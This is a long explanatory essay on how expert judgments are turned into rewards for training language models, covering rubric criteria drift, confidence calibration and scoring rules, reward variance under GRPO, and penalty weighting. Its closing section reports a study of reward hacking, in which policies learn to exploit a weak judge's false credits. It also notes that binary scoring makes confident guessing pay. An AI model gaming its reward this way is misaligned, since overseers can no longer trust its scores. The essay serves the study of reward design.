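Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out what a criterion should mean only as they grade, whereas judge validation assumes that the expert already knows. They asked nine industry practitioners to build an automatic grader for a model that extracted well-known names from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote several checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a judge. Participants edited the criteria and gave some of the model's outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with their grades.

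Grading outputs changed the criteria that participants graded by, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants wanted the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades, not because the outputs seemed bad.

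People can also mean different things by the same criterion. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second. More grades from the first participant couldn't have fixed this, because every check EvalGen had written for the criterion had the same fault.

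The participants were developers with up to 40 minutes for the task, so the study doesn't directly show how domain experts behave. But the dietitians and teachers, who were experts working in their own fields, also revised their criteria after reading models' answers. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because their participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers updating a marking scheme as they discover students' common errors.

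Drift in an expert's criteria can improve a rubric or weaken it. A physician improves the rubric when she adds a criterion after seeing a dangerous answer she hadn't anticipated. But if she stops requiring a warning about bleeding because most of the answers leave it out, she has lowered her standard to match the model. Teams could guard against this by asking experts to explain why any criterion they relax isn't something the patient needs.

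Drift also affects the order of the work. Both participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it useful. Another participant, who had not done this, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. An expert could likewise read a batch of answers, write the rubric, and regrade the earlier answers whenever a criterion changes. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that experts also need to compare answers with different scores to find which criteria separate them. The legal rubrics with so many ties might have benefited from this. A lawyer could have compared an excellent memo with a good one and written down what made the excellent one better.

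Involving people in choosing the criteria can make the grader better as well as simpler. In a separate test on product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues picked the criteria themselves and gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for nine checks from a fully automatic tool. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of doctor-patient calls, however, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used fewer checks.

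### Asking people well

Someone has to decide when experts see the answers, how to word the question and whether to allow ties. Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that these decisions need people trained to study human judgment. They point out that a question's wording affects the quality of the answer. For example, asking someone whether they prefer A or B may produce a less accurate answer than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Finding out which questions work best takes careful experiments with people, and a background in machine learning is not enough to run them.

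Irving and Askell also distinguish knowledge of a subject from skill at judging. They cite forecasting research in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and in which brief training in probability improved forecasts for a year or more. If judging a model's answers is similar, a senior physician may not be a good grader, and teams should test and train the experts they recruit.

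Their two informal debates illustrate how much the procedure can matter. In the first, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, with one of them lying, and a layperson judged who was honest. The layperson misunderstood the question and chose the liar. Because the layperson had little chance to speak, the honest expert could not notice the misunderstanding. In the second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt with questions throughout. That judge and the others who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but a physician who grades answers through a web form, with no one to ask, could misunderstand a question in the same way.

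The essay proposes a research programme and reports no systematic experiments, but later work supports its main point. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers from the same pool ranked documents quite differently depending on whether they compared them or scored them against a rubric. The test that reversed the documents' lengths was an experiment on human judgment and needed no model training. Psychologists and education researchers have studied such effects for much longer. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one.

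This complicates the usual division of work, in which training specialists design the elicitation protocol. The specialists could learn how to run experiments with people, and Irving and Askell don't show that a team needs a separate person for the job. But an engineer who has never run such an experiment may not think to check whether lawyers are favoring longer answers, or whether a grader is repeating an earlier mistake to stay consistent.

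## Who decides how confident the model should be?

None of the ten criteria in the physician's warfarin rubric covers how confident the answer should sound. To fix this, the physician has to judge how strong the evidence is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and the training specialist has to find a reward that is highest, on average, when the policy's stated confidence is honest.

### Why guessing pays

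Many rewards and tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while abstaining always scores 0, so even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right is better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this incentive helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

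The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A specialist who wants the policy to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. One with a 70% chance loses 0.2, so abstaining is better. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 as the penalty for 0.75, which contradicts its own formula. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026 has 3.)

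### What an error costs

The formula turns a threshold into a penalty, but someone still has to choose the threshold. For a question about painkillers and warfarin, the physician might want the model to answer only when its confidence is above 0.95, which makes the penalty 19. For a question about whether a heat pack helps a sore back, 0.5 might be enough.

She also has to consider that if the model declines to answer, the patient may take whatever is in the cupboard. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −3, as before, but leaving her without advice is worth −1 instead of 0. Answering is then better than abstaining when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is greater than −1, which means when *p* is above 0.5. The threshold has fallen from 0.75 to 0.5 because the physician counted the harm of not answering. An engineer could do this calculation but would have little idea what values to use.

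Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question instead, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. That makes sense for a general benchmark, but a team building a model for patients on blood thinners has a much narrower problem, and its physicians can estimate the harm. Patients also have a claim to decide, because they bear the consequences of an error and may weigh them differently.

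Telling a model how errors will be penalized doesn't ensure that it abstains when it should. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often when the prompt said errors would be penalized more heavily. But under scoring equivalent to error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have done better.

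The same experiment shows how accuracy scores discourage caution. The team had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors but also reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a training team that selected models by accuracy alone would have rejected the more careful version. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, the same procedure raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

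A threshold built into training is also hard to change afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each fixed penalty produces a policy suited to one threshold, so a team generally has to retrain the policy or pick another one if errors would do more or less harm than it had assumed. Pharmacists can catch more of the model's mistakes than patients can, so the physician needs to say before training whether the model will serve both.

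### Paying for an honest number

A model can also state its confidence as a number and let the reader decide whether to act on the answer. The training specialist then needs a *proper scoring rule*, a formula for grading probabilities that gives the best average score when the model reports its actual estimate. One of the best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

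Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this squared error from the usual reward for correctness. A right answer with stated confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

- stating 0.6 earns 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, which averages 0.36
- stating 1.0 earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages 0.20

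In general, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when the stated confidence *q* equals the true chance *p* of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. The first term grows with *p*, so the policy also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Small changes to the formula can make it favor wrong answers. If the reward contained only the squared error, the policy could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. Adding the reward for correctness removes this loophole for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, for example, gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With the reward for correctness added, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right and is stated with 60% confidence averages 0.6 − 0.67 =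 −0.07, while a wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. A specialist should spot this flaw, though a physician could not be expected to.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They left the evidence incomplete in two-thirds of the questions by removing one or both paragraphs. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. They also tested the models on six sets of questions unlike those in training.

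| Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy.

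Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the team prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 points. A medical team shouldn't assume that a model that has learned to state its confidence accurately in cardiology will do so in dermatology. None of these tests involved professional work, and an answer key already existed for all of them.

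### Confidence in medical work

Radiology is a harder case because a report makes many claims, and no simple program can check whether it is right. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a small medical model to write a report on a chest X-ray and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. An automatic judge scored each report between 0 and 1 against a reference report. The reward used the logarithmic score, which is safe here because training adjusted only the confidence rating, so the model could not increase its reward by writing a worse report.

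Before training, the model's reports scored about 0.26 on average, and its calibration error of 0.642 implies that it rated its confidence at around 0.9. Training made these ratings far more accurate, reducing the error to 0.106, but did not improve the reports.

The team also had three raters score every sentence in 50 reports. The error measured against their scores fell from 0.537 to 0.099. But the correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' scores was only 0.268, so the model's confidence was about right on average but did not distinguish better reports from worse ones very well. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a radiologist decide which reports to check. For this reason, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasizes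 a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a version that rates its confidence in each sentence out of 10. The reference reports supported 42% of all its sentences, 56% of those rated at least 8 and 64% of those rated 10. Sentences with higher confidence were therefore more likely to be supported, but more than a third of those rated 10 still lacked support. Deleting the low-confidence sentences would also have removed correct findings, so the team recommends flagging those sentences for a radiologist instead.

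Other medical work from 2026 uses confidence in a similar way. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models on questions about medical images with a calibration term based on the Brier score. In a simplified simulation that sent low-confidence answers to clinicians, its method caught more errors than the alternatives. *CARE* (2026) adds a reward term that favours high confidence in right diagnoses and penalises it in wrong ones. A specialist would need to check the exact formula, because a reward can fit that description and still encourage the model to overstate its confidence. If a right answer earned the stated confidence *q* and a wrong one lost *q*, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.2*q* and do best by claiming 100%.

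None of these methods requires an expert to write down how confident the model should be. Experts supply right answers or reference reports, and the scoring rule uses them to set the model's confidence. But the resulting number is the model's chance of satisfying the grader, which can differ from the strength of the medical evidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes this explicit by telling the model to allow for ambiguities in the grading as well as its own mistakes.

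Experts still have to judge what the evidence warrants. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" means the image is ambiguous. A model can learn to copy that phrase from thousands of reports, but the phrase doesn't show how often the model is wrong. A model could also be 95% sure that the evidence for a treatment is weak. A patient who sees only "95% confident" might conclude that the treatment works. The physician can prevent this by requiring the answer to describe the evidence in words, separately from the model's confidence.

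Disagreement among experts can also affect the model's stated confidence. If 70% of physicians would accept an answer and each verdict comes from one chosen at random, the policy earns the highest expected squared-error reward by stating 0.7. This preserves the extent of the disagreement, which a majority vote would discard, but the team needs to read 0.7 as the rate of approval among physicians rather than the probability that the answer is true.

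### Are experts good at probabilities?

There is no answer key for some professional questions, such as whether a court will enforce an unusual clause or how a rare disease will progress. For these questions, a team might ask experts for probabilities and train the model to match them. This assumes that people who know the subject can also estimate probabilities accurately.

In 1968, the statistician Robert Winkler and the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished these two abilities. *Substantive* expertise is knowledge of the subject. *Normative* expertise is skill at expressing beliefs as probabilities that are consistent with one another and reflect what the person thinks. The haematologist who wanted the extra blood test has substantive expertise, but if she is right in only 70% of the cases where she claims to be 90% sure, she lacks normative expertise. A statistician with no medical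 training could have normative expertise but lack the substantive expertise to judge the case.

Both abilities can occur in the same person. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments on how working weather forecasters assign probabilities. Weather forecasters have since become the standard example of well-calibrated professionals, along with bookmakers and expert bridge players. All of them make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. A physician who advises a patient once may never learn what happened, and a lawyer may wait years to see a clause tested in court, or never see it tested.

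People also tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions and may be underconfident on very easy ones. Training people has reduced their overconfidence somewhat, but it has been less successful at getting them to adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the question. This is a problem for model training because a team is most likely to pay for a specialist's time on the hard questions.

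### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check experts before relying on their probabilities. Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* that each expert answers one set of questions that the team needs answered and a second set, from the same field, whose true answers the team knows or will soon learn. Experts who score better on the second set get more weight on the first.

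For each quantity, an expert typically gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. Suppose instead that four fall below the range, six in each half of it, and four above, so the expert's ranges miss eight times instead of about twice. A statistical test gives a probability of about 0.006 of seeing a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were accurate, and this probability is the expert's accuracy score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could avoid most misses by making every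 range very wide. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the method can drop experts whose accuracy score is too low.

Across 33 applications between 2006 and 2015, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate, even though the questions came from their own fields. Weighting the experts' answers by performance gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally. However, Cooke was evaluating his own method, and part of the advantage comes from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. The advantage is smaller on new questions, and researchers can rarely measure it on the questions the panel met to discuss because they rarely have the true answers.

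Teams could adapt the method to training data fairly easily. Hospitals have old scans with later biopsy results, and law firms have disputes that courts have since decided. Fifteen or twenty such cases, mixed into an expert's ordinary work, would show whether she is right about 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. They would also help with the expertise problem by giving the team an estimate of each expert's reliability. Cooke and Goossens, who review 45 expert panels, also describe using the known cases to check the experts' combined judgment.

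The checking takes time that is already scarce, so it is worth avoiding when possible. When outcomes are known, the team can train the model on them directly with a proper scoring rule, without using the experts' probabilities. The experts can then spend their time deciding which outcomes count as correct and how serious an error would be. If there are no known outcomes, the experts' probabilities may be the best the team can get, but the team should first test them on cases where the answer is known. Cooke's method cannot settle disagreements about whether a precaution is worthwhile, because there is no true answer to score against.

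Experts can also be inconsistent about how bad an error is. A physician might ask for the model to answer only when it is more than 80% confident, then say in another meeting that a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a right one is good. An 80% threshold implies that a wrong answer is only 4 times as bad, and a ratio of 20 implies a threshold of about 95%. The AI training specialist can show her the conflict, but the physician has to decide which number to change.

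## Why is a correct judgment not yet a good reward?

Suppose a physician correctly prefers answer B to answer A. To train a model on her judgment, the AI training specialist has to give each answer a score, and many pairs of scores rank B first. The model learns quickly from some scores and almost nothing from others, depending on how far apart they are for the answers it writes.

### What GRPO does with a score

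GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the policy writes eight answers, each missing exactly one. Under all-or-nothing grading, an answer must meet every criterion to earn 1, so all eight score 0. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from these answers, even though each met 19 of the 20 criteria.

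All-or-nothing grading is a *binary* reward. A *dense* reward gives partial credit, most simply the fraction of criteria met. If four of the answers miss one criterion and four miss three, they score 0.95 and 0.85. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. But partial credit doesn't help the original group, because all eight answers score 0.95. They tie even if one left out a warning about bleeding and another used a technical term.

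Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly fails one of the eight tied answers on one more criterion, that answer's advantage drops to about −2.6, the lowest value possible in a group of eight. The policy then learns to avoid an answer that was as good as the others.

### Accuracy and reward variance

The problem also arises without rubrics or GRPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues distinguish a reward model's accuracy from the variance of its rewards in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order. A reward model that gives B 0.501 and A 0.500 is just as accurate on that pair as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Reward variance depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, with each answer weighted by how likely the policy is to write it.

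Their main theorem gives the minimum time training needs to raise the average quality of answers by a fixed amount. However accurate the reward model is, this minimum is proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting *V* by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum ten times longer, other things being equal.

This is because the update changes each answer's probability according to how far its reward is from the average. If all the likely answers earn nearly the same reward, adjusting the policy in any direction hardly changes its average reward. Researchers call this a flat landscape because training works by climbing a slope, and here there is almost none. The proof also shows that low variance limits how fast the slope can change, so it can't steepen soon after training begins.

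Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a reward that works well for training one model may not work for another. If a criterion requires the haematologist's extra blood test, a policy that mentions the test in half its answers can learn from it, but a policy that never mentions the test learns nothing because it always fails. Razin and colleagues prove that two reward models can each train one policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a much higher reward to a single good answer. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, which no language model has.

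A correct ranking is enough for some other uses. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, because the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter.

To test the theory, the team trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on general chat prompts, using an existing reward model instead of people as the true standard of quality. They trained five other reward models to imitate that standard, and these correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. They made a sixth by multiplying the true standard's rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but after the team put all the rewards on a common scale, its rewards had the lowest variance, 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the imitations.

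The perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one imitation of the true standard worked better than the standard itself. But with longer training, quality under the imitations levelled off sooner and could fall, since a less accurate reward gives the policy more flaws to exploit.

Variance was a good predictor of how fast the training reward rose but was less reliable for gains in true quality. Across the six reward models, its correlation with those gains was 0.83 in the main experiment, but 0.41 with a smaller policy and 0.26 in another variation. Averaging variance with accuracy raised these correlations to 0.94, 0.89 and 0.29.

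Another reason for caution in applying the experiment to GRPO is that the team used a related algorithm, RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread. If the rewards for all the answers to a prompt shrank by the same factor, GRPO's division would cancel out the change. The main dangers for GRPO are therefore exact ties and gaps so small that the judge's errors outweigh them.

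In a second experiment, the team used four publicly available reward models to train several policies. One of them gave the largest gain in true quality, 0.320, for one version of a small Llama model, and the smallest, 0.097, for another version. When the team repeated the comparison with GRPO, the gains for the first version ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290, within the variation between runs. So the best reward model may differ between policies, but the choice may not matter much. A specialist can check by scoring a sample of the policy's own answers before training.

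### Does a dense reward solve the problem?

Bansal and colleagues ran this check at Vanguard. They had the untrained model write eight versions of each question, ran the searches once, and scored the same results with several rewards. A group of eight versions had usable variance if its rewards were not all the same. After training with each reward, they measured how often the top three search results included a document with the answer.

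| Reward | Groups with usable variance | Answer in top three results |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | – | 71.9% |
| Binary: search succeeded or failed | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Search score in a few broad steps | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Dense search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Dense search score and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The hybrid reward beat the binary one by six percentage points. But the rewriter trained with the binary reward did worse than no rewriter, and the best result was only about two points better than leaving the question unchanged.

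The dense search score gave usable variance in over six times as many groups as the binary reward, but the questions from the rewriter trained on it only performed as well as the originals. Adding the expert rubric increased the share of usable groups by only three percentage points, yet it accounted for all of the improvement over the original questions. What the policy learns depends on whether the differences in reward reflect something worth learning. This evidence comes from one retrieval task and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the proportions could be quite different for medical advice.

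### Task difficulty

Specialists can also get more variance by choosing different tasks. With a binary reward and a probability *p* of success on each attempt, the chance that all eight answers tie is

*p*^8 + (1 − *p*)^8.

The chance of a tie is under 1% when *p* is 0.5, but 43% when the policy succeeds nine times in ten or only one time in ten. Easy tasks can therefore waste as much computing as hard ones. Vanguard's figures suggest that easy questions were its larger problem. All eight rewrites failed in about 18% of groups, and only 6.5% of groups had mixed results. If both figures describe similar samples, all eight succeeded in about three-quarters of groups.

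Long rubrics make all-or-nothing grading much harder to learn from. If a policy meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in only 12% of its answers, and in about 35% of groups of eight answers, all eight tie at zero. If it meets each criterion 80% of the time, it meets all of them in about 1% of answers, and 91% of groups tie. If the reward were the fraction of criteria met, groups from either policy would almost never tie. Real criteria are not independent, but the strongest model that Mehta and colleagues list for their benchmark still met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks.

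At Surge AI, the experts who wrote the tasks also tuned their difficulty by testing leading models' answers against the rubric and revising the prompt until the models succeeded some of the time. That difficulty suits a benchmark of leading models, but Mehta and colleagues trained a much smaller model. Under all-or-nothing grading, tasks that a leading model passes two times in five could be nearly impossible for the smaller model. Partial credit made those tasks usable because the smaller model already met more than half of the criteria before training.

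Prompt difficulty therefore has to suit the policy, and only the specialist has the figures to judge that. But the specialist shouldn't simply drop every prompt on which the answers tie. If all eight answers to the patient on warfarin recommend ibuprofen, reinforcement on that prompt won't improve the policy, but the answers have exposed a dangerous weakness in it. The physician could write a safe answer for the policy to imitate, so that some of its later attempts are worth reinforcing.

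### How much should each criterion count?

Mehta and colleagues give a formula that sorts criteria into three kinds before adding them up:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria broken

The specialist sets α and β, the weights on bonuses and penalties. In the team's instruction-following experiment, every criterion was required and both weights were zero, so the results don't show whether bonuses and penalties help.

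The weights on the criteria matter a great deal in the warfarin example. If all ten criteria count equally, A scores 0.9 for meeting nine content criteria, and B scores 0.7 for meeting six content criteria and the safety criterion. Training therefore favours A, the dangerous answer, even though every criterion was judged correctly.

If the safety criterion becomes a penalty of β, A scores 1 − β and B scores 6/9, or about 0.67. B wins only if β is greater than 1/3. A would still win by 0.70 to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.3, which may look severe because it outweighs two of the nine content criteria.

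The physician's ranking thus limits the weights the specialist may choose, and further rankings narrow the choice. If she also ranks a safe answer that meets only three content criteria above A, β has to exceed 2/3. If she ranks every safe answer above every dangerous one, β has to exceed 1, because a safe answer that meets no content criteria scores 0. She may not want to go that far, because leaving the patient without advice is also harmful. The specialist can have her rank such pairs without asking her to think about β. If she prefers one of two answers that meet the same criteria, no weights can reproduce her preference, and the rubric is missing something.

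A weight that works can also stop working when the rubric changes. Because the formula uses the *share* of penalty criteria broken, one violation subtracts the full β when there is one penalty criterion but only a quarter of it when there are four. If the physician adds three more safety checks, β has to exceed 4/3 to keep B ahead of A. Unless the specialist notices and raises β, her more careful rubric will penalize each dangerous mistake less.

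Mehta and colleagues describe bonus criteria as adding reward without penalising omissions. This distinction disappears under GRPO, because advantages depend only on score differences within a group of answers, and an answer that omits a bonus scores lower than one that includes it. The same is true of penalties, so the three kinds of criteria differ only in their weights.

It might seem safest to make the penalty enormous, but this has a cost. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is dangerous and meets all nine content criteria. The other seven are safe: two meet seven content criteria, three meet six and two meet five. GRPO would give them these advantages:

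| Reward | Dangerous answer | Safe, meets seven | Safe, meets five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | +1.81 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | −1.52 | +1.37 | −0.94 |
| Penalty of 1 | −2.49 | +0.83 | −0.12 |
| Penalty of 10 | −2.64 | +0.41 | +0.34 |

With equal weights, the policy learns most strongly to repeat the dangerous answer. A penalty of 0.5 corrects this and still distinguishes more complete safe answers from less complete ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 almost erases the difference between the safe answers but hardly strengthens the push against the dangerous one, because that push is already near its limit for a group of eight. The penalty doesn't affect groups with no dangerous answer, so this loss of distinction is greatest while the policy still makes the mistake often.

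Another option is to multiply scores instead of subtracting a penalty. Bansal and colleagues multiplied their search score by a factor between 0.4 and 1 that fell when a rewrite lost the user's meaning or important names. In the warfarin case, the specialist could multiply the content score by 0 whenever an answer is dangerous. Any safe answer with some useful content would then beat any dangerous one, and there would be no penalty to tune. But if all eight answers were dangerous, all would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. With a subtracted penalty, the policy would learn from the same answers to write more complete dangerous ones, which is arguably worse.

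The exact weight matters less when the parts of a reward mostly agree. At Vanguard, the expert rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward in different runs, and the share of questions with an answer in the top three results stayed between 73.6% and 74.0%. The weight matters more in the warfarin case because completeness and safety favour different answers. Specialists can look for such conflicts before training and take them to the physician. If they add a scoring rule for confidence to the reward, they need to check the rankings again.

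### Tuning a reward by trial and error

In practice, specialists often set weights by trial and error. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned on one algorithm may work only with that algorithm.

The team tested this in a simulation where a program moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but the program can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

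The team tried 5,196 such rewards with one learning algorithm and ranked them by how well the program achieved the goal. They then changed one setting, how heavily the algorithm weights future reward, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, so a reward's rank before the change barely predicted its rank after it. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward produced a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

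Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly students, to design a reward for the task. Of these, 53% submitted a reward that expressed the goal incorrectly in at least one layout of the grid. The team could assess 22 participants' rewards for overfitting, and 15 of those participants had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because the better result could come from an algorithm the participant had never used.

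The most common mistake resembles the one in the warfarin rubric. Most participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. With these numbers, the program's best strategy was to stay beside the water, collecting 0.3 at every step, and never eat, even though the ranking sounds reasonable. The participant had judged each condition separately, but the algorithm maximised the total reward over all the steps. Answer A benefits in a similar way, because its small credits for content add up to outweigh one serious fault.

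These experiments used one toy problem and no language models, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often medical or legal rewards go wrong. But the experiments do show that people experienced in reinforcement learning can design an invalid reward, even when it has only four numbers and they know the goal exactly.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real task and once to help the algorithm learn. In expert-in-the-loop training, the first definition could be a set of answers that the physician has ranked, including A and B. This ranking changes only when she changes her mind. The second definition is the specialist's formula, with its weights, penalties and partial credit. The specialist can adjust it whenever the algorithm or the policy changes, as long as it still ranks the answers as the physician did.

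## Who notices when the model is exploiting the reward?

A formula that ranks the physician's sample answers correctly can still go wrong in training, because the policy keeps generating new answers and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. One reason a bad answer can score well is judge error. Suppose the warfarin rubric requires the answer to list the warning signs of bleeding and tell the patient to get urgent help if she notices one. The judge might pass an answer that lists the signs but never mentions urgent help.

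Another answer meets every criterion, and the judge marks each one correctly. But the answer runs to three pages and tells her to give up green vegetables, when the usual advice is to keep the amount she eats steady. It gets full marks because of a fault in the rubric, which has no criterion for diet or length.

A training specialist can find most judge errors without medical knowledge by having better judges mark the same answers against the same criteria. That won't expose a faulty rubric, because better judges would also give full marks to a bad answer that meets the criteria. To catch this in medicine, a physician has to assess the answer without using the rubric.

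### When the judge gives credit it shouldn't

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) for one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) for another. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks never counted toward the reward.

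Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Some of the rise may come from the judge's random errors rather than exploitation, since these make up a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows. But random errors don't explain why the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. HealthBench scores followed the panel's reward. The policy trained with the weak medical judge went from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. For larger policies, with 14 and 32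 billion parameters, the share of wrong new credits under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

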